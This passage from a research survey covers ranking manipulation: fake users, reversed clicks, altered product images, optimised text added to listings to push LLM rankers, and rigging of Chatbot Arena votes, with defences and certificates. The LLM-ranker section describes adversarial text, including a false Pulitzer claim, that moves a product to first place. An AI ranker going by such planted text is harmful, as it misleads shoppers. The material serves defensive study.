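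They simulated three kinds of honest user and one malicious kind, whose clicks are the exact reverse of those of a perfectly reliable user. The table shows the chance of a click on a result, for the three datasets with five grades of relevance:

| Type of user | Irrelevant result | Most relevant result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| Navigational (looking for one good result) | 5% | 95% | +90 points |
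| Informational (clicking on many results) | 40% | 90% | +50 points |
| Malicious | 100% | 0% | −100 points |

Reversed clicks did clear damage with only 20% of clients malicious if the honest users were navigational or informational. The attack needed a larger share of malicious clients against perfect users. Informational users were the most vulnerable on every dataset.

A rough calculation, which ignores the order in which people read results and when they stop, shows why. If a share α of clients is malicious, the average difference in clicks between the best and worst results is 1 − 2α with perfect users, which stays positive until half the clients are malicious. Reversed ballots shrink the gaps in FRL by the same factor. With informational users the difference is 0.5(1 − α) − α, which reaches zero when only a third of clients are malicious, because the malicious clicks carry a stronger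 signal than the honest ones they oppose. This can't happen in FRL, where every ballot assigns the same set of points and a reversed ballot therefore has the same weight as an honest one.

Of the robust aggregation rules, Krum and Multi-Krum generally protected best against reversed clicks, except on the smallest dataset. But when one client in ten was malicious, search quality was usually lower with Krum than with no defence. Krum and the median rule also made results worse when nobody attacked. Fang and colleagues' attack, which tampers with the updates themselves, was more effective against the defences than reversed clicks were. The attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which disguises harmful updates well on image tasks, was weaker than reversed clicks in all but one setting.

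### Guaranteeing part of a recommendation list

Most defences against fake users try to recognize them, and an attacker can respond by making the fakes more lifelike. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, instead guarantee that a certain number of a person's recommendations will survive a given number of fake users, whatever ratings the fakes submit. The method works with any recommendation algorithm:

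1. Draw a random sample of s users from all n, and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. If the person is in the sample, record the recommender's top item for them. (The general method can record more than one.)
3. Repeat many times, and calculate the share of samples that recommend each item.
4. Recommend the N items with the largest shares.

A small sample often contains no fake users, and then the recommender it produces is the same as it would have been without the attack. Fake users only create additional possible samples, so they can add votes for an outsider but can't take votes away from an item already on the list. The votes they can add, as a proportion of the number of possible samples without fakes, come to

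σ = (s/n′) × C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − s/n,

where n′ is the number of users including the fakes and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. An item is safe from a single outsider if its share is larger by more than σ. The attacker has to cover the whole gap from one side, as when only one candidate's score can change.

Removing several items is harder, because several outsiders have to get in and each contaminated sample can vote for only one of them. To leave fewer than r of the N items in the list, the attacker must get at least N − r + 1 outsiders into it. Take the strongest N − r + 1 outsiders, and let P be the combined share of the weakest c of them. At least r items are certain to stay if the r-th best item's share exceeds (P + σ)/c for some c between 1 and N − r + 1. Certificates for the top k labels of an image also use the fact that rivals must split one pool of votes.

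The main experiments used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The smaller version has 943 users and 1,682 films, and Jia and colleagues drew samples of 200 users and recommended ten films. The formula gives a σ of 5.7% for one fake user, 12.9% for two and 21.9% for three. Any given person is in 21.2% of the samples, and the ten films share the votes from those samples, so the tenth can't have more than 2.1%. That is less than the σ for one fake user, so these settings can't guarantee all ten films against even one. They can guarantee at most eight. Against ten fake users they can guarantee at most one film, and they can't guarantee any against eleven, which is about 1% of all users.

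Those limits are on what can be proved. A real attack with eleven fake accounts might do little harm, since the proof assumes that each fake user can rate every film in the catalogue and that the attacker knows all the genuine ratings. Jia and colleagues suggest that capping the number of ratings per user would allow stronger guarantees. Using smaller samples also makes the guarantee hold against more fake users, but it reduces accuracy.

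Without an attack, the method recommends about as well as an ordinary recommender. On the smaller dataset, 33.3% of its recommendations were films the person had rated in the held-back test data, compared with 33.1% for the same algorithm trained once on all users. The main drawback is the computation needed to train 100,000 recommenders in the standard setting. Jia and colleagues reduced this to 1,000 for the largest dataset, which has ten million ratings.

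PORE doesn't protect against promotion. Even if eight of ten recommended films are certain to stay, a seller could still get a film into one of the other two places. The inflated top-k has a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to bound how many people would see a promoted item.

*Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) gives up the guarantee and builds instead on adversarial training, which exposes a model to small harmful disturbances during training so that it learns to withstand them. According to the paper, using disturbances of the same small size for everyone leaves the most vulnerable users under-protected, so its method adapts the protection to each user.

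### Altering pictures

An image search engine usually converts each picture into a point in space, called an embedding, and ranks products by their distance from the shopper's picture. A seller who changes a product photo slightly can move its point. In 2020, Zhou, Niu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, described a "candidate attack" that does this systematically. Let d(q, c) be the distance between the query q and the seller's picture c. Ranking c first means that

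d(q, c) < d(q, x)

for every other picture x. The attack adds up the amounts by which c falls short of these inequalities and changes its pixels step by step to reduce the sum, within a limit on how far any pixel may move. To demote a competitor's product, the attacker reverses the inequalities.

The tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ranked 10,000 test pictures. Randomly chosen pictures started halfway down the list on average. Pixel changes of up to 10% of the brightness range raised them to 12.7% of the way from the top, and changes of up to 30%, which are visible, raised them to 2.1%. That is a large rise, but 2.1% is still only about 210th place, far below any first page of results. Under the same 30% limit, pictures that had started near the top fell to 93.9%. Pushing a picture out of a short list is easier than getting one in, because a picture can leave by moving in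 almost any direction but must land very close to the query to enter. Promoting a picture for ten queries at once was also harder than for one, with an average place of 17.9% instead of 2.1%.

*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) followed with an attack that reorders products a shopper already sees. It alters the query picture, which an attacker might do by posting doctored product photos for shoppers to search with. The attack looks for changes that put as many pairs of products as possible in the desired order, with five products forming ten pairs. It sometimes fails because the desired order is geometrically impossible. For example, if three products lie on a straight line in the order 1, 2, 3, no query can rank them 1, 3, 2.

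The researchers tested the attack on two commercial services, JD SnapShop and Bing's visual search, using only the results they returned. With 100 searches per attack, an average of about 70% of pairs among the top five ended up in the desired order on JD and 73% on Bing, compared with the 50% expected if the attack had no effect. For the top 25, the figures were 52% and 50%. On JD, changing brightness by more than one or two levels out of 255 easily pushed the chosen products off the list.

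The two attacks can close gaps of different sizes. Assuming ordinary straight-line distance, altering a product picture so that its embedding moves by δ changes its distance from the query by at most δ and leaves the other products' distances unchanged, so the attack can only close a boundary gap of up to δ. If the query moves by δ, every product's distance can change by up to δ, so two products can change places if the gap between them is up to 2δ. A defender can therefore try to reduce δ. The 2020 paper does this by training on pictures altered to move their embeddings as far as possible from the originals. At the 30% limit, promoted pictures then rose only to 30.7% of the way down the ranking instead of 2.1%, and demoted ones fell to 7.0% instead of 93.9%. The defence makes demotion much smaller, but on a site that shows ten results, falling to 700th place is as bad for the seller as falling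 to 9,000th.

### Adding text for language models

Language models now often do the final sorting in search and shopping. In the most direct setup, the model reads a query and all the candidates, then writes out a ranked list. Other systems have it grade one candidate at a time, or compare candidates in pairs and build the list from the results. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks the first kind with a method called Rank Anything First. Xing and colleagues presented the paper at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in July 2026.

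The method adds a short passage to one product's description, building it one word or part of a word at a time. Each addition has to make the model more likely to name the product first and also read naturally after the text before it. Natural wording gets more weight when the surrounding text strongly suggests what comes next, and ranking gets more weight otherwise.

The experiments covered books, cameras and coffee machines, and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers shuffled the products before each test, because earlier studies had always put the target last. Lower numbers are better for the attacker:

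| Model | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.20 | 2.54 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.33 | 3.82 | 2.36 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.57 |

Xing and colleagues compare these average places with 5.5, the middle of a ten-product list, but they assumed this figure rather than measuring it. An example in the appendix puts a product in eleventh place, so the true average without an attack could be higher. A better baseline is the paper's control experiment, in which the added text only had to read well. The target's average place on Llama was 5.81 in the control and 3.69 with the full method, a gain of about two places. One older method averaged between 5.59 and 6.91, which suggests it had no effect once the researchers shuffled the products.

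Natural wording seems to make the attack more effective as well as harder to detect. On Llama, text chosen only for its effect on the ranking reached an average rank of 5.01, worse than text that also had to read well. Some of the effect may come from false advertising. One passage that moved a book to first place included a false claim that the book had won a Pulitzer Prize. Such a prize is a sensible reason to rank a book higher, so the remedy would be to check the claim.

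Passages written for Llama worked nearly as well on the other three open models, with average positions for cameras between 3.32 and 3.92. On GPT-5.1, the only large commercial model tested, the average was 5.76, which is no clear gain. Xing and colleagues do not claim to compromise closed models reliably. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.1, so these results are mainly evidence about small open models.

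Closed models can still be vulnerable to sellers, since the added testimonials in *SCI-Defense* worked on GPT-4o mini. It's also hard to tell from a product's average place how often it makes a particular top k. An average of 3.7 could mean that a product is nearly always third or fourth, or that it is often first and otherwise near the bottom.

The method sometimes used the same stock phrases for different products, such as praise for a stainless steel body. An operator could search listings for this repetition, though honest sellers of coffee machines presumably mention stainless steel too.

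### Knowledge, cost and the boundary gap

None of these studies tests whether measured boundary gaps predict which attacks succeed, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each attack works.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Main cost | Does a small boundary gap help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse bandwagon | Which items people widely dislike | Fake accounts | Yes, once the fake users count as neighbours |
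| *Reverse Attack* | The site's visible recommendations | Collecting data, training a surrogate, fake accounts | Probably, but it varies from user to user |
| Swapping in dummy items | Which items are dull, and what each user is about to see | Access to users' result pages | No, the gap between target and dummies matters |
| Reversed clicks | Which results are relevant | A fifth or more of the clients | Less than the strength of the honest clicks |
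| Candidate attack on pictures | The ranking model or a similar one | One altered picture | Yes, compared with how far the picture's embedding can move |
| Relative-order attack on pictures | Only the results, in the commercial tests | 100 or more searches per altered query | It matters only for keeping the products on the list |
| Rank Anything First | An open model similar to the target | Computing and about 30 tokens of text | Unknown, since the model writes a list without scores |

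The gap is most useful where the scoring rule is fixed and the attacker can change a score by only a limited amount, as in image search. An operator can then compare the gap with that limit to see which results are fragile. The gap is less useful where the system learns from the attack, because the scores on both sides of the boundary keep changing, and a product that is safe today may become vulnerable after another thousand fake clicks.

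When a language model writes its ranking as text, an operator has no score gap to measure. The operator could instead shuffle the candidates, ask again several times, and count how often each one makes the top k. A product that appears in half of the lists is evidently close to the boundary. But these repeats measure the model's ordinary inconsistency, and a well-chosen sentence could still move a product that appeared in every list or in none.

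## Reversed and deleted votes in leaderboards and pairwise rankings

Many rankings start from pairwise comparisons, such as votes on Chatbot Arena or matches in a sports league. Nobody ranks the whole list, so the organiser has to calculate each candidate's score from incomplete and often contradictory results.

### From pairwise votes to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each candidate i a positive weight wᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

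wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time and C 80% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. In practice the organiser knows the votes and looks for the weights that make them most likely. Suppose each pair meets 30 times. If A beats B 20 times and C 24 times, and B beats C 20 times, the best-fitting weights are 4, 2 and 1. Chatbot Arena's ratings are the logarithms of such weights on a different scale.

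Rank Centrality, another method, finds the weights with a random walk. The walk starts at any candidate, picks one of that candidate's opponents at random, and moves there with a probability equal to the opponent's share of the votes between the two. Each candidate's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run, and most of that time goes to candidates that beat other strong candidates. In the example, the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, again in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

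### Voters who always back the weaker candidate

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, studied what happens to Rank Centrality when some voters are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants who may do anything, including collude. Honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the simplest attack, every malicious voter always votes for the candidate in each pair with the lower true weight. The attackers need to know the true order but not how anyone else votes.

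If all voters are honest, the error in the weights shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, because chance errors cancel out. Malicious votes all err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. If a quarter of the voters in the example are malicious, A gets 50% of the votes against B and 60% against C, and B gets 50% against C. The scores become 38%, 33% and 29%, and a million more votes in the same proportions would not correct them.

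Datar and colleagues prove that, for some sets of weights, the relative error stays above a constant if the malicious share is constant. (The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true ones.) With many candidates, their lower limit approaches

(1/2b) × (b − 1) / (8√2 × b(b + 1)) × α,

where α is the malicious share and b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. This is a very low limit. Even at the value of b that makes it highest, about 1.6, it guarantees an error of less than 0.1% when 20% of voters are malicious. In the three-candidate example, the relative error is 38%.

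The experiments are better evidence of serious damage. They used 200 candidates with weights drawn at random between 1 and 100, and 100 votes on each pair compared. When about 30% of voters were malicious, the correlation between the resulting ranking and the true one was close to zero.

### Why the same tactic is weak in FRL

In FRL, if the honest clients agree, reversed ballots don't change the order until half of the clients are malicious. This differs from the theorem partly because the attacker's goal is different. The theorem is about errors in the weights, whereas FRL uses only the set of selected edges. When a quarter of the voters in the example are malicious, the weights are badly wrong, but A is still first and C is still last. Any top-k selection would be the same, so the attack would have failed by FRL's standard.

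But the order can also change well before half of the voters are malicious. In the example, all three candidates tie at a malicious share of 7/22, or about 32%, and above that the ranking is upside down. This happens because the honest voters are uncertain and the malicious ones are not. An honest voter backs A over B only two times in three, while a malicious voter backs B every time. If honest voters choose the better candidate with probability p, the malicious voters overturn the majority once their share exceeds

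1 − 1/(2p).

Overturning a majority takes malicious votes from 37.5% of voters when p = 80%, 25% when p = 67%, and only 9% when p = 55%. With weights spread evenly, as in the experiments, a malicious share α overturns the majority in roughly 2α of all pairs, so a 25% share overturns about half of them. If the malicious voters were as uncertain as the honest ones and flipped their answers, every margin would be multiplied by 1 − 2α, as in FRL, and no majority would change until half of the voters were malicious.

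The two ways of combining votes can produce the same order. When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model orders candidates by their total wins. If each voter also judges every pair according to their own complete ranking, this order matches that of a Borda count. FRL's resistance to reversal therefore seems to come mainly from the close agreement among its honest clients.

In FRL, attackers can do more harm than by reversing a ranking, because a ballot can put two neighbouring edges at opposite ends of the list. In a single pairwise vote, backing the weaker candidate is already the most harmful choice, so an attacker who wants more effect per vote has to choose the pairs carefully.

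### Filtering out malicious voters

Datar and colleagues propose a filter to run before Rank Centrality. For each candidate, the organiser has the same randomly chosen voters compare it with all its assigned opponents. For every way of splitting those opponents into two groups, the algorithm subtracts each voter's results against one group from their results against the other. Honest voters should be near the median, while voters who collude for or against some group of candidates should be far from it. If too many voters are far from the median, the algorithm drops them. A malicious voter can stay in only by voting much like an honest one, which limits the harm.

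A candidate with d opponents has 2^d splits, so a faster version handles the opponents in small batches. The method works for any malicious share below one half, but it needs more voters as the share approaches that limit. The main theorem requires 50 voters per opponent when 20% are malicious and 450 when 40% are. At one half, no algorithm can work for all weights, because if half of the voters follow one order and half follow another, the votes look the same whichever half is honest.

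With the cutoffs from the proof of this guarantee, the faster version would behave exactly like plain Rank Centrality unless there were more than 10^21 candidates. The experiments therefore used tighter cutoffs set by hand. The most effective attack on the filter was for all malicious voters to follow the same random order, and even then the error was about half that of Rank Centrality. The filter also needs each voter to answer a series of related questions, whereas visitors to a public leaderboard vote on whatever pair they are shown.

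### Changing the leader by dropping a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal changes the top k. Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, and list the pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest.
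2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two, using the rate at which the scores change as that vote's weight changes.
3. Remove the votes with the largest effects, refit the model, and check whether the order has changed.

The refit means that every change they report is real. The search can miss smaller sets, however, for example when several votes matter only in combination. These are the removals that changed first place:

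| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
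| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes decided which of two preview versions of GPT-4 came first. In both, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 preview's answer clearly better each time.

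Removing votes at random had much less effect. In 100 trials that each dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same 77 times. On every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's stability to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the version judged by a language model was also much more stable than the arenas. MT-bench also has only six models, compared with 64 in the Chatbot Arena data, which probably leaves wider gaps between the scores of neighbouring models. Those gaps clearly matter, because when the researchers took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader instead of two. With the models in second to fifth place taken out, they had to delete 63.

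Chatbot Arena also reports ranks that allow for statistical uncertainty, in which models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing which models shared first place required removing 29 votes, only 0.05% of the total.

### Flipping and adding votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this method to flipped and added votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader, with a limit of 5% of the dataset. For added votes, the search could choose both the pair and the winner.

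| Dataset | Drop | Flip | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | Not found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | Not found |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 46 | Not found |

Changing the leader usually takes about half as many flips as removals, because flipping a vote removes one result and adds its opposite. The reported counts are best read as upper limits on the number of changes needed. For example, with the same number of WebDev votes, Huang and colleagues changed the leader with 18 removals instead of 179.

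The failures to find a set of added votes are also weak evidence of safety, because the search seems to add each possible result only once, while an attacker could cast the same vote repeatedly. MT-bench's six models allow only 30 possible results.

The cost also depends on k, but it doesn't steadily rise or fall. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues needed these removals to change the top k:

| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
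|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes removed | 2 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found the same peak, with roughly 120 actions needed to change the top three but only a few for several larger values of k. Those 120 actions were added contests in which the model with the higher score always won, as an organiser might add when collecting more data. Even an expected win raises the winner's score a little, because its predicted probability was below 1. An attacker who could choose the winners, or drop or flip votes, would need far fewer actions at k = 3. The peak is probably due to a wide boundary gap below third place, while models further down the list have closely spaced scores.

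They also tried a stricter test, in which the newcomer's whole confidence interval must end up above that of the model it displaces. Meeting this test at the boundary below 22nd place took 19 removals instead of two, or 12 flips instead of one. Across the datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

An operator can reorder a leaderboard by retiring a model, without altering individual votes or intending any harm. This is a case of rank reversal. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of contests it took part in, 28 other models changed places, one of them by ten.

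### Attackers who want a particular order

In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who wants to produce a complete target ranking, rather than change one place, and can add, delete and flip any number of votes. The attack targets Rank Centrality and HodgeRank, a method that chooses scores whose differences give the best least-squares fit to the votes.

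Against HodgeRank, the attacker sets target scores by reassigning the existing scores to the candidates in the desired order. The best-fitting scores satisfy equations that link them to the vote counts, so the attacker puts the target scores into these equations and solves for the vote counts, choosing the solution closest to the real votes. For Rank Centrality, the attacker looks for a random walk whose long-run share of time at each candidate equals that candidate's target score.

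In the three-candidate example, suppose the attacker wants B to have a weight of 4 and A a weight of 2. Flipping 18 of the 90 votes achieves this exactly: ten between A and B, four between A and C, and four between B and C. Reaching a complete set of target scores thus takes many more flips than putting B first, which takes eight, all between A and B.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who can see and change all the votes can make HodgeRank produce the target scores, which is unsurprising because such an attacker effectively controls the result. Their method is more useful for finding a small change that produces those scores, and it can also handle an attacker who controls only some of the votes. They left attacks with a fixed budget for future work.

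### Fragile rankings and rigged ones

The removal experiments are not evidence that anyone rigged a leaderboard. They use the full dataset to find the most influential votes after the fact. The same kind of search shows that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games can change which team ranks first, even if no game was fixed. An odd vote may reflect an unusual preference or a careless click.

Visitors to a leaderboard can only add their own votes, not delete or reverse other people's, and they must first work out which models wrote the two answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that simple classifiers based on word counts could recognize a chosen model with over 95% accuracy on suitable prompts. In simulations where the attacker voted only when the target appeared, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but about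 206,000 prompts, because the target appeared so rarely. Moving a model from 129th place to 125th took only 381 votes, since low-ranked models had fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, who said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name. The developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests.

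Such measures work by raising the attacker's costs. Without any defences, the main expense would be about $440 to train the classifier. If the site accepted each prompt only once, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier every time, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts.

Detecting malicious voters by their preferences is harder, because an attacker can look normal by following the published ranking whenever the target model is not in the comparison. The site could publish slightly altered scores and watch for voters who follow them, but this would also mislead honest readers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested several defences and concluded that leaderboards need stronger ones.

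A leaderboard can instead publish how much rigging each claim could withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate this number for each pair of models from the contests between them. Suppose one model has won 600 of 1,000 contests against another. If the two were equal, an attacker could have produced this result by adding 200 forged wins to 800 evenly split contests, or by flipping 100 losses among 1,000 evenly split ones. The certified number is somewhat lower, to allow for chance. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, either the claim is true or the attacker corrupted more votes than the certified number. This guarantee holds however many votes the attacker corrupts, even if the attacker watches the certified numbers as they appear.

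On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the method certified the order of clearly separated models against about 2,000 forged votes. When it had to cover all pairs at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Votes between other models don't affect a pair's certificate, which removes one of the easier ways to rig a rating. The certificates cover forged and altered votes, but they don't protect against an operator who deletes a few.
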